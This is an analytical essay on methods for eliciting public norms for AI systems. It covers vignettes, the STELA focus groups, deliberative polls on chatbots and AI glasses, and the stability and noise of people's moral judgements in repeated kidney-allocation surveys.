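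Participants' norms were more precise than "be accurate" or "avoid stereotypes". They expected accuracy for a famous building or an artist's style, but not for a "South Asian family", which can look many ways. They accepted headscarves in pictures of a religious festival but objected when every picture of Muslim women included them. The image generators in the study are now several years old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. The norms still apply, but they come from a small, English-speaking and largely academic group.

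Montréal residents supplied the criteria for judging images of streets in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026). Twenty-eight residents produced more than 600 adjectives for streets, which the researchers condensed into accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve of them then scored pictures of 20 streets, first alone and later in groups. They agreed more about aesthetics than about inclusivity. In a separate exercise, 17 people ranked seven pictures by 12 criteria and barely agreed on which streets were inclusive or practical.

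Pictures poorly convey some of what residents meant by inclusivity, such as feeling accepted or safe at night. In *Street Review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) found that a single picture left out important context and that 360-degree views were too distorted to judge, so they used two pictures from opposite angles. Image quality explained some of the disagreement, but Mushkani found that people still disagreed about inclusivity when the pictures were good. Differences between groups are harder to interpret because only two participants had impaired mobility.

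The same thesis describes an image generator that the researchers trained on local people's comparisons of pictures of public spaces. When residents compared its pictures with those of the original version, 700 judgements favoured the new version, 300 favoured the old one and 1,100 were neutral. Residents therefore favoured the new version in 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference, but in only a third of all judgements. A forced choice would have hidden how often they had no preference.

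### Who decides what the conflict is?

Participants can react only to the conflicts that a scenario contains. To keep their survey short, Apthorpe's team asked only about information on a device's owner. They mention children, partners, roommates and guests as subjects for later studies, but their results could not show a conflict between an owner who wants a camera and a guest who doesn't. Weidinger's participants could not choose to guarantee everyone a minimum and then collect as many trees as possible, although earlier experiments had found support for such compromises.

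Some conflicts are hard to fit into a vignette. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) considered asking people to rate different numbers of false alarms in a system that screens air passengers. The researchers objected that a five-point scale is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring numbers, and that a conventional vignette does little to show the trade-off behind each number.

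Letting participants suggest material helps, but it does not remove the researchers' control. Qadri's team reworded prompts and chose which images to show, partly for time and safety reasons, so they called the study "community-centered rather than participatory". STELA's researchers prepared sample dialogues for their groups, and OpenAI's team picked the prompts its participants saw.

Interviewers and survey writers also choose what to ask about, so this objection applies to their methods too. Factorial vignettes at least make the choice easy to inspect, because anyone can read the list of features and point out what is missing. Researchers can also run open interviews or probes first and build the vignettes from the answers. They could then ask participants which missing fact would change their rating, something some of the kidney interviewees volunteered. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025)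 acknowledges that its cases leave out clinical compatibility, logistics and regulation.

### Do judgements of invented cases carry over to real ones?

People may not act as their answers suggest. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, defend an experiment in which participants could press a button to divert what they believed was an electric shock from five mice to one. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas were not associated with whether they pressed the button. This is a good reason not to predict what people will do from their answers to such dilemmas. It is weaker evidence that people would judge the same case differently if it were real, because a separate, smaller group answered the hypothetical version of the mouse dilemma.

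*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), however, cites earlier work to support the claim that vignettes, with their richer context, help predict behaviour better than ordinary survey questions do.

As many as 82% of Tran's participants called chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. These findings are not necessarily inconsistent, because telling a chatbot something and having its owner pass it on are different flows of information. For example, a patient who confides in her doctor has not agreed that the doctor may tell her employer.

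Researchers could avoid invented cases by inferring norms from actual practice. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) did this with website forms that collect personal information. But people often fill in a form because they need the service, so common practice may differ from what they consider acceptable.

A gap between judgement and conduct also matters less for eliciting norms than for predicting behaviour. Someone who often drives too fast can sincerely believe that cars should keep to the speed limit, and may well want a self-driving car to do so. For a developer, it matters more whether people still support a rule after living with a system that follows it. Weidinger's participants saw the results of their principle before they chose again, but the second choice was hypothetical and came only minutes later. A better test would be to let people spend a few weeks using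 a chatbot that follows their rule, and then ask whether they want to keep the rule.

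## What changes when people discuss cases in a group?

When someone changes her rating after a group discussion, the new rating alone doesn't show why. Suppose she wants a chatbot to set out both sides whenever abortion comes up, and another participant describes asking a medical question about the procedure and getting a debate about its morality instead. If she then changes her rating, she may have learned about a case she hadn't considered, or she may have noticed that everyone else disagreed with her and decided not to argue.

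Researchers who study norms for AI mostly use two formats for group discussion. In a focus group, a moderator guides a handful of people through questions or examples, and researchers analyse what the participants say. In a deliberative poll, hundreds of people answer a survey, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then retake the survey. Focus groups are better at producing reasons and rules, while deliberative polls measure how much opinions change.

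### How STELA turned comments into rules

Bergman and colleagues ran STELA between December 2022 and March 2023 with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asians in the United States. In the first stage, experts on online abuse listed themes and examples of toxic language aimed at each group. A DeepMind language model then wrote hundreds of conversations on each theme in which a user steers a chatbot into an inappropriate reply. Most of the prompts for these conversations contained words such as "subtly imply" or "veiled", because the researchers wanted borderline cases. They chose 6 to 10 conversations for each session and left out any that were very toxic or obviously harmless.

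The second stage was eight online focus groups, two for each community, with 44 people in all. Before the session, participants rated the appropriateness of each chatbot's replies on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. During the 90-minute session, a professional moderator asked them to give their reasons and respond to each other. They rated each dialogue again after discussing it, without seeing each other's ratings. The moderator also asked each community's first group what the dialogues had missed, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second session.

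In the third stage, two researchers separately went through their notes and the transcripts and wrote provisional rules based on participants' complaints and suggestions. For example, one participant's comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became the rule "Chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user." They then compared their lists, kept every rule that either had found, and merged similar rules from different sessions, ending up with 38.

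In the last stage, four experts compared the rules for the community they knew with what participants had said. Other reviewers checked the whole list against safety practice, the law and human rights. They found some tensions, but Bergman and colleagues left these reviewers' comments out of the published rules because the reviewers had not deferred to participants' preferences.

The participant objected to one reply, but the rule about rudeness covers every conversation, including one in which a novelist asks for brutal criticism. A single comment was also enough to create a rule. The list doesn't show whether one participant or all 44 supported a given rule, and people who spoke more had more chances to add one.

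Merging rules could change them too. One rule from the women's sessions was that a chatbot should not make "too many assumptions" about the user. The researchers combined it with similar rules from the Latino and Southeast Asian sessions into a stricter one, under which a chatbot should not assume anything about the user's identity, preferences or intentions "unless explicitly stated". Taken literally, the merged rule would stop a chatbot from acting on indirect signs of suicidal intent. STELA's participants may have been thinking of a chatbot that guesses someone's ethnicity or income.

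### Did participants want different things from developers?

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 STELA rules with those for three models of the time: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted all the rules into ten categories and assigned some rules to more than one. Impartiality made up 21% of the category assignments for STELA, 4% for Sparrow and none for Claude or Llama 2. Harmlessness made up 11% for STELA and between 30% and 73% for the developers' rules. STELA also had a larger share of rules about being helpful, factual and humble, for example by admitting uncertainty.

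Part of this gap comes from overlapping categories. STELA's rule against showing prejudice towards racial or religious groups was coded as impartiality, but the researchers' definition of "rights-respecting" includes freedom from discrimination. None of Claude's codings were for impartiality and 11% were for rights, while 21% of STELA's were for impartiality and none were for rights. The two rulesets may therefore have been closer on discrimination than they appear from these percentages.

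Repetition also affects the shares. The STELA team merged rules that made the same point, whereas Anthropic's list repeated some points, as Huang and colleagues noticed when they compared it with the public's. If a developer words a ban on insults in five ways, it counts as five harmlessness rules, even though the developer may not care about insults five times as much.

The choice of dialogues probably matters more. The researchers had removed the most toxic ones, partly to protect participants, so they had little reason to demand that a chatbot never threaten anyone. Bell and colleagues similarly found that annotators comparing ordinary replies rarely mentioned safety. Claude's list also covered existential risks from AI, which did not come up in STELA's discussions of prejudice and stereotypes. Developers have to write rules for every conversation a model might have, so STELA doesn't show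 that its participants cared less about harm than developers did.

The same goes for some of the participants' requests. They repeatedly complained that replies contained no links to sources, and one remarked, "It's not saying why." The dialogues came from a model that DeepMind had not yet trained to follow instructions. People who use a current chatbot with web search might have different complaints.

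STELA alone is weak evidence that the public wants more impartiality than developers do, because dialogues about slights against a group are likely to prompt rules about treating groups equally. Collective Constitutional AI adds some support. Americans in that study voted on general statements and saw no toxic dialogues, and their list still put more weight on objectivity than Anthropic's did.

Developers have since replaced these rulesets. Anthropic dropped its list for Claude in January 2026, and newer models have superseded Sparrow and Llama 2. OpenAI's Model Spec, which did not exist when STELA's groups met, makes objectivity a default. The comparison describes a gap in 2023, and researchers would have to repeat it to learn whether the gap still exists.

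### Four communities, four sets of dialogues

Bergman and colleagues also counted the rules from each community by category. These are the numbers of codings:

| Category | African American | Southeast Asian | Latino | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Impartial | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Humble | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Considerate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
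| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 30 | 21 | 21 |

According to Bergman and colleagues, African American participants emphasised helpfulness and humility, Southeast Asians helpfulness, Latinos impartiality and women consideration. The evidence for these differences is weak. Latino participants' responses were coded for helpfulness as often as for impartiality, and women led on consideration by only one coding. The widest gap is on helpfulness, which accounts for 8 of 30 codings for Southeast Asians and 2 of 21 for women. If both groups were equally inclined to ask for helpfulness, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in eight.

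Each community also saw different dialogues, all about harms to people like themselves. In one of the Southeast Asian dialogues, a user from a rural part of the region asks about a scholarship for a computer science PhD. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then changes its answer, saying that after five years as a software engineer the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant thought the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and pointed the user to someone who could. People from any of the four communities might have asked for this kind of humility and help.

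The women discussed a dialogue in which the chatbot attributed the wage gap to women taking time off to have children. They objected that this ignored women who can't or don't want to have children, which helps explain why so many of their rules were about consideration. Only the Latino groups produced a rule against the term "illegal aliens", but the experts' themes for those groups had included descriptions of Latinos as "illegals". Women or African Americans might have written the same rule if the subject had come up.

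The similarities between the communities are better evidence than the differences. All four wanted accurate information with sources, no stereotypes, no personal opinions from the chatbot and no assumptions about the user, even though they saw different dialogues. This agreement may partly reflect the study's design, because all the dialogues came from the same model and dealt with similar harms, and the same two researchers wrote the rules. The differences would have been much easier to interpret if every group had seen a few of the same dialogues, though larger samples would still be needed to establish them.

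It is also hard to tell how much the discussion contributed. In one session, a participant said that a chatbot's explanation of the digital divide was "partly correct" but left out that states "don't provide the same services to black schools". The participant could have told an interviewer the same thing. Participants had already explained their ratings in writing, so the researchers could code those explanations separately and see which rules appeared only after people had talked. The published results include a comparison of rules but not how the ratings changed.

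### Explaining disagreements about AI-written stories

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used discussion to find out why people from five African communities had disagreed about AI-generated stories. The 199 illustrated stories described everyday life with diabetes, and each was meant to fit the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu or Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa or the Xichangana community in Mozambique. Nineteen people each evaluated roughly 40 stories about their own community, marking the words and parts of images that seemed right or wrong and scoring each story's cultural fit from 0 to 100.

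Each community then met for three discussions of about two hours. In the first, participants talked about stories they had broadly agreed on, to establish a shared vocabulary. In the second, they discussed the stories they had disagreed on, and could keep or revise their views. In the third, they picked the best and worst stories overall.

The second session showed that people disagreed for several reasons. Some had missed a detail when they scored the story alone. Others had different expectations of what people in their community do, or gave different weight to details such as clothing and language. A developer should treat these cases differently, because someone who overlooked a hat in a picture can correct the score, while two people who differ over whether the hat matters actually disagree about norms. Averaging their original scores would hide which of these had happened.

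Many of the expectations were so specific that a researcher from elsewhere would not have put them in a survey. A Xichangana participant explained that nobody wears a hat to a hospital appointment, because it would be disrespectful. Another noticed that the Portuguese in the stories sounded Brazilian. An AmaXhosa participant noticed that a story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. People also criticised stories that contained no mistakes but could have come from anywhere, which suggests that a list of forbidden errors would not be enough.

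Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when people's scores for the same story differ much less than scores for different stories. It was 0.81 for the Hausa, between 0.60 and 0.63 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu, and 0.33 for the Xichangana. The Xichangana figure is misleading on its own, because those participants did agree that the stories were bad. They gave nearly all the stories low scores, with an average of 24.5, and the correlation can be low when scores differ little between stories, even if people agree.

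These figures come from the individual scores, so they don't show whether discussion brought people closer together. The scores weren't completely independent, because participants had already practised on 20 stories and discussed their disagreements. The groups were very small, with two AmaXhosa participants and six Luo.

AI judges could have replaced these people in some communities but not in others. When five models scored the same stories, their scores correlated closely with the Luo participants' scores (0.82 to 0.89). But they scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the participants did.

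### Deliberative polls on AI

Focus groups rarely show how a whole population would answer after similar discussions. Deliberative polls try to estimate this by starting with a representative sample. Most deliberative polls on AI come from a Stanford University lab directed by James Fishkin, often in partnership with Meta. According to the publication Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate a deliberative poll to collect opinions relevant to its products.

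In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). A control group of 1,108 people only answered the two surveys. The discussion participants received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. They talked by video in small groups and agreed on questions for a panel of experts. Software moderated the groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet people and stepping in when someone was rude.

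One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing them. Among Americans, 44% supported this before the event and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 34% supported it and 52% opposed it. The average rating fell by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the control group's rating also fell, by about 0.37. To estimate the effect of the event, the researchers subtracted one change from the other:

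effect = participants' change − control group's change = −0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

So more than a third of the apparent change would probably have happened without the event. People may have read about chatbots between the surveys, or thought harder about the question the second time.

The researchers made this comparison for 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 times. They found 30 statistically significant effects, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. The event clearly changed some opinions, but on most proposals participants' views did not change detectably more than the control group's. Only four of the significant effects were in the United States.

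The two groups weren't perfectly comparable. Only 39% of the people invited to the event took part, while 74% of the control group completed the study, so participants may have been unusually interested or open-minded. In Germany, participants and controls rated 13 proposals differently before the event. Five of the eight significant German effects concerned those proposals, and in all five the gap narrowed. If the initial gaps were partly due to chance, some narrowing would have occurred even without the event.

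Even a perfect control group would let researchers measure only the effect of the whole weekend. Participants read a briefing, listened to experts and talked to each other, and any of these could have changed their minds. To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers would need another group whose members read the briefing and listen to the experts but don't talk to each other.

Similar polls followed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey who discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from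 Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but less so if there were safeguards, such as users having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language. This preference is close to STELA's rule against assumptions, although the people, products and method were quite different.

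Another forum that month concerned AI glasses, which Meta sells. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how 319 Americans rated three ways of deciding what the glasses record:

| Who decides what to record? | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | No answer or don't know, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses alone | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% | 13% → 4% |
| The glasses, after asking permission | 41% → 46% | 29% → 33% | 15% → 4% |
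| The user | 73% → 86% | 9% → 3% | 10% → 2% |

Opposition to glasses that decide on their own rose by 18 percentage points, but support fell by only two. Most of the rise matches a drop in the share of people who chose the middle of the scale or gave no answer. The event seems to have helped people form an opinion more often than it made them abandon one. Support and opposition both rose for glasses that ask permission, and the average rating hardly changed.

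Support for letting schools and workplaces set their own rules also rose, from 63% to 80%. Participants' views on public places are harder to turn into policy. After the discussions, 65% opposed having no rules there, but only 39% wanted governments to decide and 24% wanted companies to. The most popular answer, chosen by 68%, was that people should decide for themselves "based on social norms and expectations", though many of those norms may not exist yet, as with chatbots.

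The control group for this forum took both surveys, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares its answers with those of participants only for the survey before the event. Some of the changes in the table may therefore have happened even without the forum, as some did in 2023.

### Learning or conformity?

Participants in the glasses forum learned more about AI vocabulary than about how the technology works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a chatbot's "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say what kind of data language models use, barely more than before. This knowledge may be enough for deciding whether glasses should record strangers, but probably not for judging whether a particular safeguard would work.

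The changes could be a sign of conformity, because on glasses the clearest shifts favoured the side that was already ahead. People who lean the same way tend to lean further after talking to each other, which psychologists call group polarisation. They may want to fit in, or they may hear more arguments for the popular side, including some good ones.

Following the initial majority would not produce some of the changes in the 2023 poll, although following a persuasive expert could. American participants had leaned towards letting chatbots use past conversations without informing people, but ended up opposed. When asked before the event how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, 34% of them chose "every time it responds", the most popular answer. Afterwards, only 19% chose it, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. On both questions,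 participants changed significantly more than the control group.

If people were only conforming, differences between groups should also shrink, and some did. In 2023, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. In the glasses forum, urban, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals before the discussions and on two afterwards. But the number of proposals with significant differences by education increased from one to seven. These results are fragile, because no comparison between individual pairs of groups was significant and only about 4% of participants had not finished high school. Still, they don't suggest that everyone moved towards the same opinion.

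The organisers may also have influenced participants. In the glasses forum, 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national samples from nine countries between 2023 and 2025, and in every one the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after the event, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have become more optimistic because they learned about AI, or because a company that sells it helped organise the event. But participants also became more opposed to glasses that start recording on their own, so they didn't simply adopt views that would suit Meta.

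Researchers could better distinguish between these explanations by comparing the small groups within a poll. Everyone gets the same briefing and hears the same experts, so if each group moves towards its own initial majority, the discussions must be the cause. Surveying participants again a few months later would also help, because people who gave in to the group have little reason to keep their new opinion once the group has gone, while those who heard a good argument may still remember it.

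## Do people have settled norms for a method to find?

Surveying people again a few months after a discussion is informative only if they would otherwise have given the same answer twice, and people often don't. In the 2023 deliberative poll on chatbots, some opinions shifted even in the control group. Those people may have had norms all along and reported them imperfectly, or many of them may have had no norm until somebody asked, in which case a better method wouldn't find one either.

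### Finding an answer or building one

If people have settled norms, a participant who says that a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion already held that opinion before she was asked, and a bad question can only make her answer less accurate. The other view is that she had never considered the matter and builds an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), illustrates this second view with a baseball umpire who says of his calls, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

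Slovic's main evidence comes from gambling experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein. In a Las Vegas casino, they offered people two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, people priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

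A fixed ranking of the two bets can't explain this. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, because both are amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, repeated the experiment hoping to discredit it and got the same result. Other researchers eventually made the reversals disappear by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when people tell a researcher how a chatbot should behave.

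The effect also appears in questions about public policy. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. (Adding an equal-treatment option to the Moral Machine's questions is a different matter, because it let people express something they couldn't express before.)

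The two views predict different results when researchers ask again. If people hold settled norms, they should repeat their answers apart from occasional mistakes, and rewording a question without changing its meaning should make no difference. If they build their answers when asked, rewording should shift many of those answers in the same direction. Repeating a question word for word is a weaker test, because the same cues can lead someone to build the same answer every time. Participants may also have no opinion and answer only to be cooperative, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Those answers should vary from one time to the next even if the wording stays the same.

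Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both patterns in people's ratings of chatbot conversations and prompts. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. In a separate dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the ratings of two differently worded prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a rephrased version.

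These examples don't show how common each pattern is, because the researchers selected cases with large gaps before sorting them. They also separated non-attitudes from built answers largely by whether the content seemed worth having an opinion about. The test of rewording used only three pairs of equivalent prompts, on which 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people differently framed versions of moral cases and concluded that framing is a reason to doubt some moral judgements, but not all.

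### The same kidney cases, up to ten times

The most thorough repeated surveys concern who should receive a donor kidney. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Participants made 60 choices between two patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six choices, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

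Response stability is how often a person gives their own most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. With two options, the lowest possible score is 50%, but guessing usually scores higher. A person who tossed a coin for each of six presentations would score 66% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

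When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, answers were about 99% stable. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time, and only five of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated case the same way each time. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. Participants in that study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. Answers were least stable when the two patients came out almost level under the weights the person gave to each feature in other choices.

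*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, out of 1,410 who started. The six repeated cases appeared twice per session. Participants changed 6–20% of their answers on average. They were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and much less stable when the features were evenly divided. The people who dropped out might well have been less stable than those who stayed.

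Someone can also change how they decide without changing their answers to six particular cases. To detect this, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Model stability is the extent to which two of these models make the same predictions about new pairs of patients, after allowing for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

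If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Model stability was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart.

Some disagreement between these models comes from fitting them to limited data. To check this, Boerstler's team simulated people who always followed one strict rule. Models of the same simulated person agreed on 88–89% of pairs (not corrected for chance), compared with 80–81% for the same real person and 73–75% for different people, so real participants did seem to change how they decided. More surprisingly, two models of the same participant from different days agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different participants.

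Instability makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were below the median on both kinds of stability with the 147 who were above it on both. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less stable participants. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everybody's choices, but that model predicted everyone's choices less accurately than the individual models did.

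Part of the gap would remain even if the models had learned people's views perfectly. If a participant departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. But that error rate would stay constant from week to week. In three out of four tests, models trained on one session tended to get worse over time for the less stable participants. Either these participants' views were changing or their answers were becoming noisier.

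### What noise does to a majority

Suppose that everyone has a settled view on whether a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion, but that each answer comes out the wrong way round with probability e. If a share p of people want neutrality, the share who say so will be

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The first term counts supporters who answer correctly, and the second counts opponents who slip. If p is 80% and e is 14%, these are 68.8% and 2.8%, so the survey finds 71.6% support. The same formula, rearranged, is

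observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

With e at 14%, every majority keeps 72% of its distance from one half, so real support of 80% is measured as 71.6%. Surveying more people makes that measurement more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 80%. The majority is still a majority, but it may fall below a required threshold. Collective Constitutional AI required about 85% agreement in each opinion group. If votes there were as noisy as answers to hard kidney cases, a principle would need the real support of nearly 99% of a group to reach that level. Votes on mild general principles are probably much less noisy.

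A researcher who knows e can undo the damage:

p = (observed share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

In one of Boerstler's cases, 52.9% of answers favoured the patient with a dependent over the one who would gain more years of life, and average stability was 86.4%. If e is 13.6%, the corrected share is 54.0%. Boerstler and colleagues note that instability makes it hard to be sure which patient people really favoured, but noise of this simple kind would have made the lead look slightly smaller than it was. The small sample is a bigger source of uncertainty, since 52 people leave a margin of roughly ten points either way.

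To estimate e, the chance that an answer is a slip, researchers have to repeat the question. If they ask twice, a person's answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 14% of people change their answer between sessions, e is about 7.6%, though it is easy to mistake the 14% for e.

The correction also assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. For example, if 55% of people want neutrality but the question mentions "honest answers", 20% of them might slip and answer against it, while only 5% of their opponents slip the other way. The survey would then find only 46% support for neutrality. Correcting for the average slip rate of 13% would lower the estimate to 45%, further from the true 55%.

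Ghafouri and colleagues found a hint that inconsistent raters err towards leniency. Annotators with less consistent ratings judged prompts to be about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of this difference may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 can't be very inconsistent. The finding also compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one person's mistakes tend to be lenient.

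Finally, the formula assumes that everyone has a view. The same 71.6% could come from a population in which 28% have no view and guess, 58% firmly want neutrality and 14% firmly oppose it. A developer should treat that public differently from one in which 80% want neutrality and everyone occasionally answers against their own view. The average stability would be similar in both, so researchers need to look at its spread. In the first population, guessers would be near 50% and everyone else at 100%, while in the second, most people would be somewhere around 86%. In the kidney case above, 15 participants never changed their answer, eight were below 70% and the rest were spread out in between, so neither description fits.

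### Consistent people with inconsistent answers

Even someone with settled norms can give unstable answers if those norms conflict. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a person who wants both to save as many lives as possible and to protect her family, but must choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. If she answers differently on different days, neither answer is a mistake. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 kidney interviews.

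Boerstler's team points out that a person who doesn't care which patient is chosen may also alternate between them. A developer could safely pick either option for that person, but not for someone who is torn. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report conflict and indifference. In their simulations, this reduced the number of questions needed to learn someone's priorities. The simulations didn't cover the possibility that real participants might use these answers to skip hard questions.

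A more awkward problem is that some norms concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, a participant may want a chatbot to treat two political parties alike. She would be happy for it to write a joke about one party's leader or to refuse, as long as it does the same for the other leader. Her norm is settled, but she can't use it to answer a question about one joke alone.

Flanigan and Si prove that, under their assumptions, a norm about the overall pattern of decisions can have no effect on someone's choices about single cases. In their example, a person cares mainly about dividing benefits equally between two people but slightly prefers one of them, a relative. Equality doesn't determine who should benefit in any single case, so the slight preference decides every answer. A model trained on those answers would learn to always favour the relative, which is close to the worst possible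 rule by the person's own standards. The proof concerns an idealised participant, but researchers should still ask about the rule itself as well, or show several decisions together.

### Noise or learning?

A changed answer might also mean that someone changed their mind for a good reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tried to find out how often this happens. In three sessions about a week apart, they asked people about the same six dilemmas, in which one person would have to die to save five. Between the first two sessions, an average of 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, typically moving about half its length.

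Most of these changes didn't look like learning. People who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again in the third session, whereas someone with a good reason for a new opinion should tend to keep it. Only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. This is good evidence about how opinions change over a week without intervention, but weak evidence about changes that follow new information or a long discussion, because participants received neither.

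The kidney data are harder to interpret. Over the sessions, the more stable participants relied on fewer of the patients' features. Keswani and colleagues give two explanations, which can't be told apart from the choices alone. These participants may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case their early answers are better evidence of what they value. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better evidence.

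Similarly, high stability doesn't prove that a method has measured what it was meant to measure. A participant who always picks the patient with more children will give very stable answers, even if she adopted this rule to get through 60 questions quickly. Among participants who rated the importance of each feature at the end of the survey, the most stable described their own choices least accurately. They tended to name more features than they had used, though the differences between groups were only borderline significant. People can also misunderstand a question the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" will consistently rate the wrong quality.

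Excluding unstable participants could make the results worse. In both kidney surveys, slower answers tended to go with lower stability, so a stability filter might remove people who were thinking hard about difficult cases. A participant in the kidney interviews who realised halfway through that working hours might matter would also have looked unstable.

### Which answer should count?

Two participants might each answer the neutrality question five times, one with yes, yes, no, no, no and the other with yes, no, yes, no, no. Both say no three times, but the first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems unsure. A developer who wants one answer from each of them has several options.

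Nearly all surveys use participants' first answers, which is cheap. Participants give these answers before they get tired, notice what the researchers are interested in or hear anyone else's opinion. First answers may also be close to how users would react to a chatbot's reply in ordinary life. But participants are least familiar with the question at that point, so their first answers probably depend more on its wording than later ones would.

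The last answer benefits from practice and any thinking done in between, but it also reflects every influence along the way, good or bad, and depends on when the researchers happened to stop. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated immoral events, talked about some of them with a chatbot for five minutes each, and rated them again. If the system under discussion can change people's opinions like this, their later approval of its behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they want from the fact that it satisfies their stated preferences.

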